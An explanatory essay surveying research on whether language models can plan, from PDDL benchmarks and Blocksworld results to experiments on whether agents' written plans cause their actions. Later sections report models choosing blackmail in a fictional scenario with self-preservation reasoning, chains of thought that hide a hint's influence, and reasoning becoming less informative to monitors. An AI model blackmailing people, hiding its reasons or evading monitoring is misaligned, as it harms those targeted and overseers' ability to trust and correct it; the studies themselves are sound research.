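If using a plan means executing it, someone first has to find a plan that can be carried out without further thought. The planning program STRIPS did this for the robot Shakey. Researchers have since defined this task precisely, and from 2022 they used it to test language models. The models did so badly that many researchers concluded they could not plan at all. Some papers still repeat that conclusion, although it is now out of date for the strongest models.

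### States, actions and goals

In a classical planning problem, the planner knows everything relevant about the starting situation, nothing changes unless the agent acts, and each action always has the same known effects.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, give the standard definition. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "block C is on block A". Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before the agent can take it. It also has effects, which are the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). If the preconditions hold in state s, the action produces a new state:

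s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts, and an action changes the state by removing some facts and adding others. A problem consists of the available actions, a starting state s₀ and a set of goal facts G. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when that action is applied and all the facts in G are true at the end.

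Planning programs read these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits each one into two files. The domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, a much-used domain in which a hand stacks blocks on a table, the action of putting a block down looks like this:

```
(:action put-down
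  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

Here `?ob` stands for any block. Before the action, the hand must be holding the block. Afterwards, the block is on the table, it is "clear" (nothing is on top of it), and the hand is empty. The names only help human readers. If you renamed `put-down` to `xq7` throughout both files, a planning program would find the same plan.

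### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld has three other actions: picking a block up from the table, unstacking it from another block, and stacking it on another block. The hand can hold one block at a time and can only take a block that is clear. Suppose that C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
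|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B, which is on C |

Suppose the planner takes the two halves of the goal in the order I stated them. It unstacks C and puts it down, then picks up A and stacks it on B. These four actions are legal and achieve half the goal. The next action, picking up B, is impossible because A is on top of it. The plan is therefore invalid, even though each action serves the goal. VAL, the program that planning researchers use to check plans, would simulate the sequence and report the unmet precondition at step 5.

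Avoiding this mistake takes two kinds of reasoning, which *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) distinguishes. Transition-level reasoning is about single actions, such as whether the hand can pick up B now and what would be true afterwards. State-space-level reasoning is about what the agent can still reach from its current state, and a planner at step 3 needs it to work out that it should deal with B before A.

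A valid plan can be longer than necessary. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues' *PlanBench*, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan was correct but took six steps instead of four, because it first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. Planning researchers call finding any valid plan "satisficing" planning. Finding a best plan, which is a shortest one when all actions count equally, is called "optimal" planning and is much harder.

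### The case that language models cannot plan

The main Blocksworld test in *PlanBench* has 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 was given one solved example with each problem and wrote a valid plan for 206, or 34.3 per cent. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people one problem each from the same set, and 39 found a valid plan. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, GPT-4's success rate was 14 per cent. Its average success rate across domains was about 12 per cent.

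That average included a disguised version of Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues renamed the actions and facts with misleading words, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and an empty hand became "harmony". Drew McDermott had put disguised domains into the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs were general. With no solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, one of the 600 with misleading names, and none with random strings for names, although the problems had the same structure in all three versions.

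Training on planning problems did not fix this. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained to plan in Blocksworld produced no valid plans when tested on a renamed version. It tended to write actions from the original Blocksworld instead of using the new vocabulary, even when the researchers gave it the first step as a hint.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, built these findings into a general argument:

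1. Planning takes knowledge of what actions do, and it takes assembling actions into a sequence in which no step spoils another.
2. Language models have plenty of the knowledge, because they have read about weddings, journeys and recipes. A "wedding plan" from a model looks good because nobody checks whether its steps interfere with each other, or because a human quietly fixes it.
3. A model takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the problem, so it can't be reasoning its way through the combinations. It must be retrieving something approximately right.
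4. Retrieval depends on familiar words, which is why renaming ruins the plans.
5. A model cannot rescue itself by checking its own work, because its checks come from retrieval too. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to map-colouring-style puzzles, its score fell, because it passed over correct answers it had already found.

The third step applies only to a model that has to answer at once. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before answering uses far more computation than one that writes ten. Kambhampati and colleagues say in a footnote that chain-of-thought prompts and step-by-step training change the nature of the original prompt or training. That is true, but developers soon changed the training.

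The paper also argues that models can help with planning in an "LLM-Modulo" arrangement, where a model proposes a plan, a reliable external checker such as VAL lists its errors, and the model tries again. The checker rejects any wrong plan, but the model may never produce a correct one. Valmeekam and colleagues had tried this in the 2023 study on problems that GPT-4 had already failed. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 in Blocksworld and 35 of 50 in Logistics, but only 5 of 50 in Blocksworld with misleading names. So the model could use criticism well when the names had their usual meanings, which fits the retrieval explanation. But because the system repairs a plan before anyone acts on it, it is also a good planner for an executive that runs plans as programs.

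### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers). Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) had run it on their tests, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8 per cent of the 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6 per cent for the best earlier model. It solved 52.8 per cent of the version with misleading names, on which no earlier model had reached 5 per cent, and 37.3 per cent of the version with random strings as names.

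The model solved only 23.6 per cent of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems made impossible by adding a contradictory fact to the goal, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. It cost $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 problems on an ordinary personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, with a guarantee that every plan was correct.

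*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the same group's follow-up, keeps the LLM-Modulo proposal and describes reasoning models as "significantly better–but still fallible" generators of candidate plans within it. This description is far from the claim that models retrieve and cannot reason.

In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains. The full o1 model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode tied for the highest success rate, at 63.4 per cent. All the models struggled in a domain where a robot bartender has few hands and must clean each glass, and in another where a robot tidies a house and objects block its reach. Goebel and Zips also measured how much of each plan could be carried out before an illegal action, which was 73.4 per cent for o1 and 51.1 per cent for Claude. Two models with the same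 success rate can therefore differ a good deal in how far a robot would get with their failed plans.

### Three hundred and sixty new problems

The strongest evidence of change is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), whose current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. All three are planning researchers and designed the comparison by their field's standards. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than a thousand steps.

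Each model got one attempt per task. The prompt contained the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had no tools, so they could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three leading planning programs, giving each 30 minutes per task on one processor core. Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track of the 2023 competition, performed best of the three.

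The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. In the "scrambled" columns, random strings replaced every name in the files. Scrambling makes no difference to Scorpion Maidu.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, mind allergies) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
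| Floortile (paint a floor with robots) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers (collect and send data on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **152** | **231** |

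The improvement was fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1, released only months before GPT-5, solved 20 with ordinary names and none with scrambled ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the jump. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, solved 157 tasks with ordinary names and 93 with scrambled ones.

I would not give much weight to Gemini's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu, because it comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. Without those two domains, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 tasks to 156. Gemini solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu in Rovers, and it also did poorly in Sokoban. Boxes in Sokoban can be pushed but not pulled, so one wrong push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. The word "rival" in the paper's title seems about right, since whether Gemini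 surpasses Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains.

Some of these tasks also need less search than they appear to. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works if the length of the plan doesn't matter. A general planning program isn't given this method and has to search an enormous number of arrangements. The model instead has to keep accurate track of the blocks over hundreds of steps. That is an achievement, since o1-preview mostly failed at 20 to 40 steps, and the plan is useful to an executive however the model found it. But the success comes partly from knowledge of the domain, which Kambhampati and colleagues always granted that models had.

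Scrambling the names is supposed to remove such knowledge, but it didn't entirely succeed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Corrêa and colleagues found, in the reasoning that Google shows users, that the model regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It might work out, for example, that a puzzle about unnamed things on a grid was Sokoban. It never recognised the other four domains, yet its score there fell only from 141 to 134. Its score in the four it did recognise fell by the same number, from 104 to 97. Most of Gemini's performance therefore survives without familiar names and without recognising the puzzle.

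The language models needed far more computing than the planning programs, which ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were scrambled, and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. For a problem already written in PDDL, a planner is usually the better choice.

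There is also no guarantee that a language model will find a plan when one exists, or that its plan will be valid or the shortest possible. Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning, and they say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

### What critics still say

Papers from 2026 disagree about how much the new results change. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* still cites the work of Valmeekam and colleagues for the view that even reasoning models cannot reliably plan. If "reliably" means nearly always, that is fair, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. By the same standard Scorpion Maidu failed on 126, and nobody says that it can't plan. (It does at least fail without handing over a wrong answer.)

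*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that the best models have closed much of the gap with classical planners, but says their scores still drop substantially when names are scrambled. It treats this as confirmation that the models exploit knowledge of the world and do not search. GPT-5 fits that description fairly well, since it solved a quarter fewer tasks after scrambling, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6 per cent fewer. A drop could also have other causes, because long random strings are easier to miscopy and leave less room for reasoning under a token limit.

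Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, kept the Blocksworld problems the same but renamed a growing share of the predicates, the words used to state facts. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with no predicates renamed to 40.0 per cent with all of them renamed. The model never refused, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. This is good evidence that vocabulary affects performance separately from the difficulty of the problem. It is probably not evidence about the strongest models, because every problem could be solved in at most 12 steps, and o1-preview had already done much better on problems of about that size in 2024.

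*Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports a finding by Shojaee and colleagues that reasoning models beat other models on moderately complex puzzles, but that both kinds fail once the puzzles get complex enough. I think this is right but doesn't show much by itself. Every planner fails at some problem size, and the size at which the best language models fail has increased a lot in two years.

### Trips and shopping

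Most people who ask a model for a plan want something like a holiday itinerary, and models still score low on this kind of task. In TravelPlanner, a test from 2024, models must plan trips that fit a budget and other constraints. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best prompting methods of the time produced an acceptable plan in 0.7 per cent of cases. Adding automatic critics in an LLM-Modulo loop raised that rate about sixfold.

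Later tests are different and mostly harder, so their scores don't form a single trend with earlier ones. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), the best model produced a fully correct travel plan in 35.0 per cent of cases. It met most of the individual requirements, but a single broken constraint, such as an exceeded budget, makes the whole plan incorrect. For example, a model that has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements will meet all of them only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

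*TREK* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6, which performed best and produced a fully feasible trip on 46.2 per cent of 533 solvable tasks. The median system did so on 6.6 per cent. GPT-5.6's plans were free of invented facts on 94.9 per cent of tasks and physically possible on 86.3 per cent. It correctly refused 97.0 per cent of the impossible requests, compared with o1-preview's 27 per cent on impossible Blocksworld problems, though the two tests have little else in common. Failure to satisfy the traveller held it back most, as it met all stated and unstated needs on only 50.7 per cent of tasks.

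The goal of a classical planning problem is fully specified in PDDL, so VAL can check whether a plan reaches it. A travel itinerary can obey every rule of time and space and still be wrong for someone who dislikes early flights but didn't say so. This difference may be why models haven't improved equally at both kinds of planning. On a few measures in *TravelEval* (2026), GPT-5 was only slightly better than the much older GPT-4o, whereas on the competition problems it was far ahead of GPT-4.1.

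### A complete plan before any feedback

A survey by Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models for Planning*, separates open-loop from closed-loop planning. In open-loop planning, the model chooses the whole sequence from the starting state:

(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) = arg max p(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ | s₀)

In closed-loop planning, it chooses one action at a time in the light of what has happened so far, as in the ReAct loop.

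The competition problems test open-loop planning. Gemini can try out moves and correct itself in its chain of thought, but it gets no outside feedback until it has finished the plan and VAL has checked it. The program view relies on this skill because an executive that is not allowed to improvise needs a plan with no mistakes.

Agre and Chapman's first doubt about the program view was that finding such a plan is too hard computationally. On problems of this size, for a model with enough computing power, that doubt now looks weaker. Their other doubts are untouched, because PDDL assumes them away. Nothing in Blocksworld moves by itself, the domain file supplies every detail, and each block has a unique name. A model could get a perfect score here and still use its plans as a mere resource when it fixes a bug, or ignore them. (Carrying out a long procedure that someone else has supplied is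 a different skill again.)

The test also leaves out repair during a task, though *PlanBench* has a separate "replanning" test that comes a little closer. The researchers carry out part of a plan until the hand is holding a block, then put that block on top of another, report the change to the model and ask for a new plan. GPT-4 solved 48.1 per cent of these problems, more than it did when planning from scratch. But the model was given another complete description and asked for another complete plan, so it did not have to notice that anything had gone wrong or judge whether the old plan would still work.

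*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) directly compared writing a complete plan in advance with acting step by step. Four models attempted 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. When the model wrote a complete plan first, the best set-up solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks. When an agent acted step by step through tools, with one illegal action ending the run, the best set-up reached only 40 per cent.

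That gap is odd, because acting should not have been harder than writing a plan. The agent could have read the task description through its tools, written the same plan as before and carried it out within its step limit. Each action returned only an acknowledgement, so the agent had to make a separate query to see the current state. The agents changed the state far more often than they queried it, and most of their failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. The models include Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model several generations behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap between the conditions is more informative than either score.

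## Whether the written plan causes the action

When an agent writes "next, run the tests" and then runs them, there are three possible explanations. The written plan may have caused the action, so that a different plan would have led to a different action. The plan may be commentary on a choice the model made in some other way, for instance from the latest error message alone. Or the model may hold a plan in its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), and the written version may omit or misstate it.

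An experimenter can delete the plan, change it, or put irrelevant text in its place. The explanations predict different results:

| | Delete the plan | Change a step | Substitute irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The text steers** | The action changes, unless the agent would have chosen it anyway | The action follows the change | Same as deletion |
| **The text is commentary** | No effect | No effect | No effect |
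| **The model has a hidden plan** | Little effect | The action keeps to the hidden plan | Little effect |

The commentary and hidden-plan explanations predict almost the same results, so distinguishing them requires an experiment on the activations. Replacing the plan with irrelevant text of the same length also tests whether writing a plan helps only because more tokens allow more computation. If so, the irrelevant text would help as much as the plan.

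A hidden plan is harder to sustain in an agent than in a single answer, because a plan from step 3 can affect step 40 only if the model recomputes it from text still in its prompt.

### Removing the plan

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) made an early case that an agent's written thoughts are commentary rather than a cause of its actions. The study used the household game from the original ReAct experiments and rewrote the thoughts in the two worked examples in each prompt. In one version, a stock phrase unrelated to the task replaced the thoughts. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3 to 36.6 per cent, and the rates for two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four points, one up and one down. When both examples came from a different type of household task, no model succeeded more than 6.6 per cent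 of the time. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's gains came from the similarity of the examples to the task, not from the content of the thoughts.

Claude Opus, the strongest model tested, doesn't fit that conclusion. With the stock phrase, it fell from 34 of 60 tasks (56.6 per cent) to 18 (30 per cent). The experiment also changed only the examples, not what the model wrote during its own run. Current agents generally need no worked examples, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

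Deleting a plan can also make it look idle when it isn't. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave customer-service agents tasks in which they could usefully look up either of two records first. One plan put record A first and another put record B first, with the rest of the wording unchanged, and some runs had no plan. In retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9 per cent of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9 per cent with no plan, and 0.3 per cent with the B-first plan. The effect of switching plans is the sum of two gaps, A-first against no plan and no plan against B-first:

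90.6 ≈ 6.0 + 84.6 percentage points

Deleting the A-first plan made only a 6-point difference because the agent mostly chose A anyway, apparently because of A's position in a list. A deletion test alone would therefore have understated how much the agent used the plan. In a separate test, Li and colleagues reversed the customer's list of orders or reservations, and the share of no-plan runs that began with A fell by 63 to 98 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. The effect of switching plans stayed between 97 and 100 points in either order. Liu and colleagues saw a related asymmetry in bug fixing, where two models reproduced the bug less consistently with a plan that omitted the reproduction phase than with no plan.

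This is good evidence that plans can steer agents, since the models used tools and could reason before each call. But the agent received the plan as a developer instruction instead of writing it, and either order of lookup was harmless, so it had no reason to depart from the plan. A plan that directs the next step also may not help the agent finish the task. Over 1,080 full tasks, the change in success rate from having a plan ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points, and none of the retail or airline differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

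A plan's direct effect may fade as the run goes on. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B state a plan early in 80 household tasks. They replayed each run without the exchange that contained the plan and compared the activations just before each action with those from the original run. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the gap was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. However, the replays kept the later thoughts and actions, and parts of the plan may have survived in them. In a small exploratory run with Qwen3-32B, which writes long reasoning before it acts, the gap grew over time.

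Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when the scaffold discards old messages. The success rate was 56.7 per cent with the full history, 22.0 per cent with only the standing instructions and four recent messages, and 20.7 per cent when the scaffold also kept the plan. These rough figures come from a single archive and have no error bars, but they suggest that a plan is a poor substitute for the record of what the agent has seen and done.

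### Changing the text just before an action

Experiments on the model's own reasoning give more direct evidence of steering. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent had to archive every unlocked log file and leave locked files alone. A background job occasionally switched a file's lock and reported which file it had switched, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work out whether a file was locked from the history in its prompt.

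For each of two small Qwen models, the experiment used 400 saved moments from such runs and varied the text just before the next command. The table shows what share of each model's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different run | 82.1% | 40.0% |
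| A correct table of the locks | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Dots had almost no effect, so the content of the reasoning matters. More surprisingly, the correct table helped much less than the model's own reasoning, even though the table contained every fact the model needed about the locks.

Mouseli and Moayedi then made 114 pairs of histories for Qwen3-8B that differed only in whether one file was locked. The model never moved the locked file when using the reasoning it had written for the locked version. When given its reasoning from the unlocked version, which the prompt contradicted, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair, so the model seems to act on the part of the reasoning that settles what to do next, which is the part most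 like a plan. When the lock had changed during the run, swapped reasoning still had this effect on Qwen3-8B but barely affected Qwen3.5-9B.

Older reasoning had much less influence. Over eight turns, deleting the reasoning from earlier turns changed Qwen3-8B's violation rate by half a percentage point, provided the model reasoned afresh each turn. Switching off the fresh reasoning raised the rate by 21 percentage points. Over sixteen turns, keeping the old reasoning cut the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent, but old reasoning could also mislead the model. In 75 cases, the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the file in 31 of these cases with its earlier notes in context and in 10 without them. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 to 21. A checklist written at step 3 can go out of date in the same way, and reasoning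 at every step gives an agent some protection when it does.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar transplant with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that had to fetch a key and get through a locked door on a small grid. They combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, and made the model choose a move immediately. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made on that map. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice often switched its preference. This worked every time when the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95.

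Both experiments test one decision at a time. The grid agent also gets the whole map again at each step, with no record of earlier steps, so each move is much like answering a separate question.

### Planning sentences in a chain of thought

What happens if the model can go on reasoning after the change? Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied this in single answers to ten hard mathematics problems, using 20 chains of thought from a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They cut each chain off before a sentence Sᵢ and had the model write the rest 100 times. They then compared the final answers that followed Sᵢ with those that followed a replacement Tᵢ with a different meaning:

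importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(answer | Tᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (D_KL) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they match. Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each 6 and gets 20, but the first 6 needs only three. Its thirteenth sentence proposes converting the number to decimal and then to binary, after which its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rises sharply. Researchers miss this effect if they stop the model right after that sentence and demand an answer, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to.

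Planning sentences are also hard to remove permanently. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes decided to blackmail somebody. When the researchers deleted a planning sentence, the model often wrote something equivalent later. Planning sentences stood out from the rest in their effect on the decision only when the researchers kept resampling until the idea did not reappear. A single deletion can therefore understate a plan's effect, for a different reason from the one Li and colleagues found.

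Macar and colleagues also inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, but these had almost no effect. The models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences the models had generated themselves, with the same intended meaning, worked much better. One added sentence could switch the move in the grid experiment, probably because Okcu and colleagues forced an immediate choice, while Macar and colleagues let the model continue and correct itself. Current agents usually reason again before they act, so editing an agent's plan probably affects its actions less than the transplants suggest. None of these experiments included the most direct test, which would be to edit a plan that an agent had written for itself partway through a long task and then let the agent run to the end.

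### Plans in the activations

Models can prepare for words they have not yet written. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers saw it preparing rhymes such as "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in many models, using simpler methods. Altering activations could change which rhyme a model produced or how it answered a question, which shows that the activations helped to cause the outcome.

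This is planning over a few words within a single call. It shows that a model can have an unwritten plan, but it is little evidence of whether an agent could keep one through 50 calls.

The model has often chosen its next action before it states the choice in its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the grid agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the chain of thought. When the model later stated a decision explicitly, its preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The statement therefore usually reports a choice already made, but the earlier reasoning may still have influenced that choice. Early in the chain, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35, and it switched preferences six times on average before settling. The transplants suggest that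 the text it wrote before then helped it settle.

Okcu and colleagues had less success when they edited the activations directly. They targeted a place where the activations showed how decided the model was, but the edit produced the intended move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than a random edit of the same size. Other decisions are easier to control this way. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that changing an agent's activations at one point made it act directly instead of asking for help it didn't need. With Phi-4, this worked in all 24 test cases, and random edits at the same point never worked. The failure on the grid may therefore mean only that Okcu and colleagues edited the wrong place.

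Even an edit that changes a model's judgement may not change its action. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), three models first judged whether an action was safe and then chose what to do. Changing the activations before the judgement could strongly shift it, but had no reliable, specific effect on the later choice. The experiment kept the written verdict the same throughout, so it doesn't show how changing the verdict would have affected the choice.

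### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the considerations that actually produced the answer. Researchers often test this by putting a hint in the question. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models may use such a hint and never mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from 12 models that a misleading hint had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its final answer, and in 11.8 per cent it did so in neither. The rates may differ for agents, since these were single answers. Still, a supervisor who reads only an agent's closing message could miss a good deal that is in its reasoning.

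A chain of thought can influence a model's answer even when it misrepresents the reasons for that answer. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and copied their opening sentences into the same question with the hint removed. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced the answer through many small choices in the reasoning, such as whether to go back and check something. They call this "nudged reasoning". In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, so the model's stated motive seems to have been commentary, whereas the plan in the same chain of thought did affect the decision.

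Models can sometimes identify faults in their own reasoning that they did not point out while writing it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own answers in a separate session. It flagged a step as clearly illogical in all 13 answers where people had confirmed an unacknowledged shortcut. It also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, so this is weak evidence that the model knew about the shortcuts when it took them.

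OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less informative to the people or programs that monitor it for signs of trouble.

### The dispute over whether traces are reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should not call this text reasoning.

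1. Training typically rewards a correct final answer and puts no direct pressure on the text before it. It can therefore reinforce false or irrelevant steps that happen to come before a right answer.
2. Resemblance to human scratch work proves little. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the only difference at the next step is one more token in its context.
3. The proper test is whether the prompt and the trace together lead logically to the solution. Studies that check this rigorously find that they often don't.
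4. A reader who takes the trace for a derivation will therefore trust the answer too much.

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reached a similar view by varying whether a prompt showed the final answer. Performance depended far more on seeing the answer than on the reasoning steps, and the paper suggests that the reasoning may often be a rationalisation of an answer already known or expected. But a model that can see the answer has little need to work it out, so this result is weaker evidence about tasks where the prompt doesn't include the answer.

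A few extra tokens can also matter more than the argument about "aha" implies. In the binary-digits problem, one sentence changed the course of the solution. There is a theoretical reason to expect this on hard tasks. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do only a limited number of computations in sequence for each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it start the next computation from there. Text should therefore matter most when a task has many steps that depend on each other, and it may have no effect when the model could have answered at once. The file-system results fit this, since the model had to combine several events to know which files were locked. The jump in classical planning performance after developers trained models to reason before answering fits too, although the models also changed in other ways.

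*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people take to think through a problem is reasoning, even if it differs from human reasoning, because it can yield new information.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the text improves performance, and they exempt research on how it helps the model from their criticism, naming *Thought Anchors* as an example. They object to treating the text as an explanation that a user can rely on, and the hint experiments support this objection. A trace can still cause the action when it fails as an explanation, as the nudged chains of thought did.

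They also exempt an agent's tool calls, because these have a meaning outside the model. A checklist written through AGCodex's `update_plan` tool is hard to classify because it is a tool call, but nothing outside the model depends on whether the agent follows it.

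## How closely agents follow a plan they are given

A plan that changes an agent's next action may lose its influence over the following fifty. To study whole tasks, Liu and colleagues collected 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, the bug-fixing scaffold that suggests a four-phase plan but does not enforce it.

The experiments used four models: GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI; DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model; DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model; and Devstral-small, a small coding model from Mistral. They worked on about 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and on 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. An agent solves a problem if its patch passes the project's tests.

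Each model attempted the problems under eight versions of the instructions:

| Setting | Plan in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Standard | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
| No plan | Only a request to fix the issue |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Existing tests added | Run the project's existing tests, then the standard plan, then run them again |
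| Summary added | The standard plan, then summarise the changes |
| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminder | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

### Scoring a run against its plan

Software sorts the actions in each run into phases and writes the run as a string of letters. For example, the DeepSeek-R1 run that repaired `nanops.py` becomes NRRPVVVPV. Liu and colleagues then compute three fractions.

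- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
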